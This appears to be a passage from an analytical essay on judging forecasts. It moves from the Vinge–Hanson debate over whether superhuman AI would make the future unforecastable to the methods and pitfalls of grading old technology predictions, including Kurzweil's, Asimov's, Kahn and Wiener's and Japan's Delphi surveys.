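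Nielsen's definition rebuts the claim that the future is "unknowable", but it isn't much use for measuring foresight, because the result depends on how we divide up the possible futures. If the options are that humanity survives or dies out, equal probabilities put extinction at 50%. If we split survival into "more people than today" and "no more people than today", equal probabilities put extinction at 33%. Measuring skill against a stated baseline avoids this problem and also shows how limited his examples are. Almost every physicist would give the same answer about faster-than-light signals, so a forecaster who gives it does no better than a sensible baseline. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions after superhuman AI, and those are what most people want to know about.

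He was more persuasive on how far a wall would extend. Humans are far more intelligent than bacteria but have not displaced them, largely because the two mostly need different things. Superhuman machines might similarly dominate some activities and leave others alone, so ordinary human life could remain about as predictable as before. Vinge agreed that this coexistence was plausible. A wall could therefore exist for scientific discoveries but not for, say, marriage rates, so a test should score each subject separately.

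### Lead time and the special date

Hanson had already stated the central disagreement in July 1998, before the organized debate. A member of the list, Eugene L., had argued that most past predictions now look ludicrous, and that prediction gets harder as the Singularity approaches. Hanson replied that any forecast made at time A about a later time B gets harder as the gap grows, which is no reason to believe in a wall. A wall requires his special time S, and some additional difficulty for forecasts made before S about things after it. In terms of skill:

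gradual fade: skill = f(B − A)

wall: skill = f(B − A) − penalty, if A is before S and B is after it

Here f is whatever curve describes how forecasting skill ordinarily declines with lead time. Ludicrous old predictions are evidence about f, but not about the penalty.

Suppose forecasts have a skill of 0.45 at two years, 0.25 at six and 0.10 at ten, and that superhuman AI arrives in 2040. The table shows what happens if forecasts made before 2040 have no skill for later years.

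| Forecast made in | 2 years ahead | 6 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2036 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2039 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2041 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With a gradual fade, every row would look like the one for 2028. If we plotted skill against lead time, forecasts from all four years would lie on the same smooth curve. With a wall, each year's forecasts would follow that curve until they reached 2040, and then their skill would drop sharply. If we plotted skill against the date being forecast instead, the drops would all line up at 2040.

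The row for 2041 follows from Hanson's definition, which adds difficulty only to forecasts that cross S. But the goldfish comparison implies that only forecasters who had become smarter would recover. Those with unenhanced minds would still score zero in 2041 and afterward, just as goldfish don't start to understand people after living among them for a year.

The penalty also doesn't have to remove all skill. Vinge's milder wording would fit a fall in skill from 0.25 to 0.15 at six years. Hanson granted that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken the fog", so he could have accepted a small step too. They would then disagree about the size of the step, which neither estimated.

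Hanson asked for an argument that the special date exists. Eugene L. had said that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes", and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that a vast region lies between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

Vinge's paper contains a better argument, the strongest on his side. Every forecast anyone has scored comes from a world where the most capable minds were human. They took about twenty years to grow up, died within about a century and could not copy themselves. Much social forecasting relies on these facts, though forecasters seldom mention them because they have always been true. Superhuman AI could quickly make several of them false, so a good record of past forecasts doesn't answer the argument.

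The strongest point on Hanson's side is that this gives us reason to expect more surprises, but not a complete loss of foresight. Some assumptions would fail, but others, such as physical limits or the scarcity of energy, might hold. Someone who believes in a wall has to explain why so little would be left to reason from, and Vinge conceded that he had only an intuition. In *Singularity*, a message written near the end of the debate, Hanson (1998) concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

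### How fast change could look like a wall

Faster change in the world might be a simpler explanation for even a sharp drop in skill at S. If change runs ten times as fast after 2040, a forecast made in 2039 about 2041 has a lead time of two years but spans eleven years' worth of change at the old rate, one before the speedup and ten after. Its skill would then be like that of an eleven-year forecast, a little under 0.10 instead of 0.45. On a graph this would look very much like a wall, even though nothing incomprehensible had happened.

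Hanson came to think that his real disagreement with Vinge was about speed. In *Singularity*, a message of September 7, Hanson (1998) found the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that another billion years of technology could produce a world we can barely imagine. But Vinge expected something similar a few years after superhuman AI.

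Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and he doubted this because growth had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before about 1900, although human brains ran no faster. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold of ability before they made a large difference. This seems fair, because the computers of 1998 did calculations for researchers but could not do the research themselves. The philosopher Max More also expected slower change, "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, other people's cooperation and physical experiments that take time.

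Researchers could separate fast change from a real wall by tying some questions to milestones instead of dates. For example, they could ask what share of income will go to wages once the world economy is twice its present size, however long that takes. If forecasters did badly on dated questions but as well as before on milestone questions, fast change would explain most of the failure. If they did badly on both, the evidence for a wall would be stronger. Forecasts made after the event would show whether skill recovers, as in the last row of the table, or whether unenhanced people stay in the position of goldfish.

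Such a study would need to put similar questions to forecasters every year or two, from well before superhuman AI arrives until well after. The researchers would have to date its arrival from tests of what AI can do, without looking at the forecasts. Otherwise a believer could put S wherever the forecasts went wrong. The researchers should also include questions that AI barely affects, such as the number of large earthquakes in a year, to check that the forecasters hadn't become worse. Even then, superhuman AI arrives only once. If a major war began in the same year, it could produce much the same drop in accuracy, and asking thousands more questions wouldn't show which of the two had caused it.

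### What can be tested before the event

Vinge listed many signs that the Singularity was approaching. In 1993 he expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leading to true technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster, and thought the time they took to become familiar had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. In 1998 he added an end to crippling shortages of scientists and engineers in the most effective research organizations. Another sign was how people built very large software systems. He expected these systems to become too complex for programmers who kept specifying everything in advance, and thought a turn to "non-deterministic, biological approaches" would be a powerful clue that the Singularity was coming. Today's neural networks, which developers train on data instead of programming line by line, fit that description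 fairly well. In his 2005 talk he also listed signs that the Singularity would not happen, including the failure of large software projects and weak demand for faster hardware.

Vinge deserves credit for making claims that people could check. But these signs are evidence about whether superhuman AI is coming, and even if all of them appeared, he could still be wrong about the wall.

The idea that prediction gets harder as the Singularity approaches is more relevant, and researchers could test it now by comparing five-year forecasts made in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 on similar questions. If the forecasts' skill fell from each decade to the next, that would suggest the horizon is moving closer, as one would expect if change is accelerating. If their skill held steady, that would be evidence against a gradual approach to the Singularity, but not against a sudden wall, which would only affect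 forecasts for dates beyond it.

Researchers can also partly test the goldfish comparison by checking how well people predict machines that already surpass them in particular fields, but nobody can measure the size of the penalty in advance.

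## Whether old forecasts can be graded fairly

Old forecasts can test a rolling horizon only if someone can say which of them came true. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for graded collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from them. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the foundation, looked at old forecasts by three science fiction writers in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) and was more encouraged. He agreed that the record is hard to judge, but thought people could still read the forecasts and form a reasonable opinion.

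### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

The first obstacle to grading old forecasts is vague wording. A forecast from 1964 reads "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", but nobody wrote down how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

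Muehlhauser contrasts these with forecasts that are precise enough to judge. One from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of US cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. Grading even these takes some judgment. The fuel forecast was right for new cars sold in 2000, which averaged about 28.5 miles per gallon in official tests, but too high for all cars on the road, which averaged about 22. The carbon dioxide forecast was only about 3% above the actual level of roughly 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of 53, and the actual rise was about 42. A grader who allows a 5% error would pass this forecast on the level but fail it on the rise.

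Sometimes a forecast is clear but reliable data to grade it are missing. One forecast from 1967 was that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who checked it for a study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

A third problem is that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities. A fourth is that there is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were.

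His other three obstacles are that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers; that the studies could not show why some forecasters did better than others; and that old forecasts may differ from the ones his foundation makes when it chooses grants.

These three matter less for finding a horizon than they did for Muehlhauser, who wanted advice on making grants. Even careless forecasters would refute a thirty-year horizon if they reliably beat a good baseline at that range.

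The first four obstacles are more serious, but only some are permanent. A patient researcher can often find the missing facts or set aside forecasts that are too vague, but can't recover a probability that the forecaster never stated. Without that probability, the researcher can't calculate a Brier score, though they can still check whether the forecaster was right more often than a rival who answered the same questions.

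### Two verdicts on famous futurists

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right. He chose science fiction's "Big Three", Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, after remembering the phrase and looking up who it referred to. He then asked a research firm, Arb Research, to find and grade the forecasts in their nonfiction.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for forecasts, both with software and by hand. Graders marked each forecast correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and noted whether it was about a technology itself or its effects on the economy or culture. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient forecast with no trend to base it on. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each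 entry they got it to correct.

The table shows the results for forecasts at least thirty years ahead. The percentages leave out the ambiguous ones.

| Forecaster | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

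Asimov's forecasts impressed Karnofsky. Asimov wrote in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke's forecasts were solid and Heinlein's were bad. He called the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and said this was a judgment call because he had no benchmark.

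The totals depend a lot on the 69 ambiguous forecasts. The three men together got 44% right if these are left out, 37% if they are counted as wrong, and 52% if they are counted as right. Most forecasts also had no clear date, so Arb gave each the average lead time of the same author's dated ones. That is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it makes the data much less useful for measuring how accuracy falls with lead time. Only 18 difficult forecasts about technology had clear dates and could be marked right or wrong. The three men got 11 of those right.

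The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough clear forecasts whose dates had passed. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu thought they tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially.

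The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Luu did not grade Asimov, Clarke or Heinlein, so he and Karnofsky directly disagree only about Kurzweil. Luu also graded forecasts strictly as written. He shows how much this matters with nine forecasts that Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made in 2004. Yegge got 4.5 of them right as written, but between seven and eight with credit for getting the general direction right.

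They also had different aims. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people sometimes get surprising forecasts right, while Luu was looking for reliable methods. A person who is right 10% of the time about very unlikely inventions might have real foresight and still be a poor guide for someone deciding what to build.

Even graders with the same aims can reach opposite conclusions. Justin Rye reviewed Heinlein's forecasts for the year 2000 and found them laughably inaccurate. In *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, another reviewer graded the same forecasts in the same format and found them "both bold and accurate" on the whole. Some of Arb's grades could also reasonably be reversed. For example, Heinlein wrote in 1949 that we would have space travel in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong, taking it to mean travel for large numbers of people. He also wrote that "all aircraft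 will be controlled by a giant radar net" run by an electronic brain, and Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots.

### What hindsight does to a grader

Anyone who grades old forecasts knows what happened, and in 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments showing how strongly such knowledge affects judgment. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Fischhoff also told each of the other four groups a different ending, so three of them had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

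Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The first group gave a Gurkha victory 21%, and students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. Since false endings also raised the estimates, the students could not simply have been recognizing what made a British victory likely.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, or as other students without that knowledge would. They still rated the supposed ending too likely, so telling a grader to ignore the outcome is not enough. In another study published that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students for probabilities before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened,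 most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This is a good reason to grade what forecasters wrote at the time and ignore what they now say they meant.

When an old forecast comes true, hindsight can make it look too obvious to deserve credit. Kurzweil expected China to be a major economic power by 2009, and readers who discussed the grades his forecasts received disagreed about whether this was obvious in 1999. One pointed out that China was already the world's seventh-largest economy and growing fast. Another replied that people had once been just as confident about Japan, whose growth then stalled.

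Hindsight can also make a vague forecast look brilliant, because the grader, knowing what happened, fills in the missing details and credits the forecaster with them. "Two mighty towers will fall" seems to describe the attacks of September 11, 2001, but a reader in 1999 could have taken it to mean that two institutions would fail.

Arb's difficulty ratings are vulnerable to the first of these errors, since they require the same judgment that Fischhoff's students got wrong. If forecasts look easier once they have come true, graders will wrongly exclude some hits from the difficult group, which would make the writers' record on difficult forecasts look worse than it was. The three writers' combined success rate was also surprisingly similar in the two groups, at 40% for difficult forecasts and 45% for the rest. Either the writers were unusually good at difficult forecasts, or the ratings don't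 measure difficulty very well.

### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and several people have graded it, including Kurzweil. John Rennie reports Kurzweil's own count in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Of 108 forecasts for 2009, Kurzweil considered 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, by which he meant they would come true within a few years. He considered three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

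For *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the forecasts instead. He split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine of the eighteen people who offered to help graded statements as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They gave 531 grades: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. A second group, on a volunteering website called Youtopia, separately graded almost the same statements. In 2020, Armstrong recruited a larger panel for the 2019 forecasts, and 34 people gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements.

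| Graders | Forecasts | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 67% |

Kurzweil does not seem to have published a similar count for 2019. In a later review of 147 forecasts, he put his accuracy at 86%. Luu's 7% comes from grading a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of the 86%. Other outside reviewers have also been harsher than Kurzweil. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the forecasts for 2009 wrong.

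Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and his graders comes from how he reads ordinary words. He had written that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. When a critic said this hadn't happened, Kurzweil answered that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had also forecast that people would commonly use translation software on telephone calls, and he defended this by pointing to phone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009.

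Rennie's best example is Kurzweil's statement in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear". This could mean only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, but many of those devices were already on sale in 2005. This suggests that graders should check whether the reading that makes a forecast true at its due date also makes it true on the day it was made. If it does, the forecast predicted no change.

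Strictness also explains part of the difference between Karnofsky and Luu. Karnofsky counts "weakly true" as a success and rates Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that a forecast that is only weakly true is false as written. If weakly true forecasts don't count as successes, Kurzweil's score falls from 42% to 27% for 2009 and from about 24% to about 12% for 2019. Both are still above Luu's 7%. The rest of the gap may come from using a different list of forecasts, or from how graders divide up long ones. For example, Kurzweil correctly wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, but wrongly added that people would commonly wear them in rings and earrings. He scores 50% if a grader counts this as two forecasts and zero if the grader counts it as one.

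A more generous theory is that Kurzweil was right about what would happen and wrong about when. People could check this by grading his forecasts for 2019 again in 2029, but they would need to set a limit on lateness first. Most of them describe things that stay true once they become true, such as a technology coming into use, so his score should rise with time even if his dates contain no information. It would be better to record how many years late each forecast was than to move the deadline.

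### How far the graders agreed

To measure disagreement about the 2019 forecasts, Armstrong turned the grades into numbers, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. Zero means everyone agreed, and 2 means half the graders said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97. All the graders agreed on only five statements, and they marked all five false.

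That average compares with a spread of about 1.46 for all the grades together. If graders had drawn their grades at random from the overall mix, the average spread within a statement would have been close to 1.46. Squaring both figures shows that at least 44% of the variation in the grades came from people disagreeing about the same statement. The rest reflects real differences between statements.

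Using many graders largely solves this problem. About 29 people graded each of the 2019 statements, so random disagreement would move a statement's average grade by only about 0.2 points. The 2009 statements had about three graders each. Armstrong gave no comparable measure of agreement for them, but if the graders disagreed as much as the later ones, the averages could easily be off by half a point. Errors of that size would have little effect on Kurzweil's overall score, which pools hundreds of grades, but they could make it much harder to tell which kinds of forecast did well.

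Adding graders does not remove a bias that they all share, and a consistent total does not show that there is no such bias. Armstrong got almost the same result when he gave each of his nine volunteers equal weight, but the share of statements marked true was 12 percentage points lower in the Youtopia group. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, whereas Armstrong gave each of his volunteers a random order. Together, the Youtopia volunteers graded 171 of the 172 statements, so they did not avoid the easy ones, but individuals may have picked statements on which they already had firm opinions.

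One reader suggested that volunteers might not know how far the latest technology had spread, and so might mark true forecasts as false. Kurzweil might make the opposite mistake and think new technology was more widespread than it was. The reader proposed showing graders Kurzweil's evidence for each forecast and counting how many changed their minds, which would be a good test.

### Written rules and blind grading

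Armstrong's instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, deal with several of these problems. He told graders to judge the forecasts against the world as it was in 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years, and to assume the forecasts were about the United States unless Kurzweil said otherwise. Graders had to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the forecast. If the wording was ambiguous, they had to work out what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and not give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong also told them not to mark a forecast down for being trivial.

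That last rule keeps hindsight about difficulty from affecting the grades, but it means the 42% measures accuracy, not skill. A forecast that computers would get faster counts as much as one that few people in 1999 would have believed, so difficulty still has to be measured separately.

Researchers could go further by dividing the work among three groups. The first would decide what each forecast means and how large an error to allow, before anyone looks up the result. This works best for numerical forecasts, because hardly anyone remembers figures such as the average fuel efficiency of cars in 2000. The second group would look up the facts without seeing the forecasts, and the third would compare the forecasts with the facts. None of the groups should know who made the forecasts, since admirers and critics of Kurzweil may read the same sentence differently.

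It's harder to hide the outcome of a forecast about mobile phones from people who own them. In such cases, researchers could at least measure how forgiving the graders are by giving half of them the real forecast and the other half its opposite, such as "few people will carry portable computers in 2009". If a large majority of each group marks its version true, the wording is too vague or the graders are too generous, and the forecast should not count.

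New forecasts have a simpler solution, which Muehlhauser calls a "human judge" approach. The forecaster accepts that a question is vague, names the people who will decide it, and predicts their verdict. The forecasting website Metaculus did this for a question about whether a disputed kind of nuclear reaction would prove effective before 2019. The question named two judges, and three physicists who would vote if the judges disagreed. Such a forecast is partly about the judges, who may also refuse to decide or die before the date arrives. Researchers can't do quite the same for a forecast from 1964, because any panel they choose today already knows the outcome.

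### Famous forecasts and missing failures

Good grading is of no use if the forecasts are a biased selection. People remember forecasts that came true or failed in an amusing way. Failures can also disappear because old websites go offline, or because writers who were wrong, for instance about China in 1999, have no reason to link to what they said.

The remedy is to choose forecasters by a rule unrelated to their accuracy, as Karnofsky and Luu both tried to do. Karnofsky's choice is imperfect because Clarke owes some of his reputation to having described communications satellites in 1945, although he would have been a famous novelist anyway. Luu admits that he picked Yegge and the other successful forecasters from memory, which could select people who had been lucky, but he says that Yegge's forecasts continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him. A stricter test would count only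 forecasts made after the researcher chose the forecaster.

A related trick is to make many forecasts and mention only the hits. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 forecasts and gets 4% right can list 20 successes, enough for an impressive web page. A reader who sees only part of a record can easily be misled. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein had expected people in 2000 to still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another text in which Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay.

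To prevent this, researchers should fix a body of writing in advance and grade every forecast in it. Arb's collection covers only about a third of the three authors' nonfiction. The gap does little harm if the missing two-thirds are similar, but essays with famous successes may be easier to find. Researchers should also publish how they counted, because the total number of forecasts depends on who counts them. Kurzweil found 108 forecasts for 2009 in a book from which Armstrong got 172 statements.

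### Forecasts that stand or fall together

Splitting a book into statements makes the sample look larger than it is. The five statements by Kurzweil about 2019 that every grader marked false were all about people meeting through lifelike images or virtual touch. He was mostly wrong about one thing, convincing virtual reality, and the graders counted it against him at least five times.

Sometimes one forecast comes true because another fails. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first prediction false and the second true. Kurzweil got credit for the second because no roads had become intelligent.

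Statisticians have a standard correction for this when forecasts fall into groups of equal size:

effective number = number of forecasts ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

If the 105 forecasts for 2019 came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results in each group, they would carry as much information as 35 independent forecasts. The margin of error would be about 1.7 times as large as it would be for 105 independent forecasts. The group size and correlation here are illustrative, since nobody seems to have estimated the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would have to group the forecasts by the assumption they share, preferably before grading them. They could then check how much the overall score changes when they leave out one group at a time.

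### Finding a baseline

The lack of a baseline is the hardest of these faults to repair. Futurists mostly list things they expect to happen, which in effect gives every item the same answer, so we can't use their lists to measure discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Even if Asimov had given every forecast in the table a probability of 44%, the share that came true, his skill compared with that base rate would be zero. We can't judge how good he was from his list without knowing what other people would have said.

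Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasters with a poll of educated people from the same time, but such polls rarely exist. One reader who discussed Armstrong's results had a small substitute, a copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in which he had marked, as a high school student, the forecasts he agreed with. If enough readers had done this, we could check whether Kurzweil was right mainly where everyone agreed with him or also where they didn't. Another reader proposed using a self-described psychic as a control group, because his book of predictions came out in 1998. He predicted that the standard computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, but a typical new computer that year had well over ten times as much.

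More conventional rival forecasts would be better. For any forecast about a quantity, researchers can extend the trend using only data from before the forecast. For other forecasts, they can find articles on the same subject from the same year and grade those by the same rules. Documents from the time are also the best protection against misjudging, in hindsight, how difficult a forecast was. Admirers praise Kurzweil for writing in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and information services. Rennie found a 1987 newspaper report that the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. This shows that the idea was familiar, but Kurzweil's forecast still had some value, since the same report said that such services had disappointed in the United States. Language models trained only on old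 text might one day supply such baselines automatically.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast may also come true because people acted on it. Around 2000, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps predicting how quickly chips would improve. Luu, who was following them at the time, recalls that companies raced to beat the roadmap and for a while they did. A researcher who grades the roadmap as an ordinary forecast would give the industry too much credit for foresight, because the industry partly controlled the outcome.

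A researcher could deal with this by checking who read each forecast and scoring separately those whose readers could affect the outcome. Forecasts of things that the forecaster tried to prevent are useful here. In the 1990s, Microsoft's executives wrote in internal memos that the web browser could become a platform more important than Windows. The company tried to stop this but failed, so the executives can hardly have brought it about by predicting it. Luu gives them no percentage because the memos don't contain forecasts with dates.

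## What scored collections of technology forecasts show

Several researchers have graded large collections of old technology forecasts, each using a single rule. The share they found correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the rules, especially whether a forecast had to get the date right or only had to come true by a deadline.

### Forecasts with a deadline

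*The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains one of the best-known lists, which names 100 technical innovations they thought very likely to arrive before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had done so.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Albright graded the list. Eight people with experience in science and industry rated each innovation from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. About 45% of the innovations averaged 2 or lower, which counted as correct. Cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers got the best ratings. Human hibernation, mining with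 nuclear explosives and cheap missile defense got the worst. The judges often disagreed, but the overall percentage seems reliable. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about 90–95% of the innovations to arrive. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 arrived, their Brier score is 0.45. Giving each innovation a 45% chance, the base rate, would have scored 0.25, so their skill is about −0.8.

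That number reflects overconfidence. Like other futurists' lists, the 100 innovations can't show discrimination, because Kahn and Wiener gave them all the same answer. But they also listed 25 innovations that they considered less likely, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If someone graded those the same way and found that a clearly smaller share had arrived by 2000, that would show some discrimination 33 years ahead.

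An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), covers longer lead times. Wise checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, but predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

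Japan has a much larger record. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when hundreds of technologies will arrive, looking up to thirty years ahead. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows how forecasts from the first five surveys had turned out about twenty years after each survey.

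| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The falling numbers in the "fully realized" column don't necessarily mean that the horizon moved closer and the future became harder to foresee between 1971 and 1991. The share realized at least in part did not fall, and NISTEP, the government institute that ran the later surveys, notes that they gradually took in more topics from basic science.

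The first survey's result also makes its forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were. According to NISTEP's summary of the fifth survey, graders assessed 530 of the original 644 topics. They seem to have left out topics that experts expected to come true in 1992 or later, unless those had already done so. That would add early successes to the total without adding any failures.

By 2010, about 70% of the topics from all five surveys had come true at least in part, according to NISTEP's *Have the Technologies Named in Past Surveys Been Realized?* (2010, in Japanese). Topics that experts expected to come true earlier were realized more often, but this is poor evidence that accuracy falls with lead time, because those topics also had more time to come true late. A topic expected by 1980 had thirty extra years by 2010, compared with five for a topic expected by 2005.

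### Why military forecasts scored so well

The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources published or written in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields and could give partial credit. The average forecast earned 0.76 out of 1, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half right.

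A forecast earned full marks if, by 2020, any developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it, even experimentally. This rule makes sense for people who decide what research to fund, since a technology may be ready long before an army needs it. But it doesn't penalize predicting something that already exists. A forecast from 1996 was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had owned a stealthy cruise missile since the early 1990s. Another, from about 1999, was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, although Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s.

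Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun to work on a flying gunship, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. A reader in 1999 would have had to guess which to trust.

Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active. That is a weak test of foresight, since Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion energy would pass it. More seriously, Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that none of the five sources predicted.

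A smaller study that they describe had a better design. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and that the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Since the forecasters also had to say what would not happen, they could not score well just by being optimistic. But someone tossing a coin would do at least this well about one time in twenty, so the result is only modest evidence of foresight.

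### Two studies that disagree about lead time

Two studies by one consulting firm, The Tauri Group (later Bryce), graded forecasts using criteria beyond a deadline. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. About 38–39% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with only 14% of those made eleven or more years ahead. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the firm expanded the collection to 1,055 verified forecasts in 2012 and that short-range forecasts again did best.

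Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts from the same firm. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018)obtained 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. This time accuracy did not fall with lead time. Forecasts were right 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond twenty.

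Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years in either direction. If a forecast gave its own range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range.

The 30% rule can hide a large fall in accuracy as lead times grow. Suppose events are equally likely to happen at any time within nine years of the predicted date when the lead time is ten years, within 18 years when it is twenty, and within 27 years when it is thirty. The table compares the 30% rule with one that always allows three years either way.

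| Lead time | Average error | 30% rule allows | Right by 30% rule | Right within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.5 years | 3 years | 33% | 33% |
| 20 years | 9 years | 6 years | 33% | 17% |
| 30 years | 13.5 years | 9 years | 33% | 11% |

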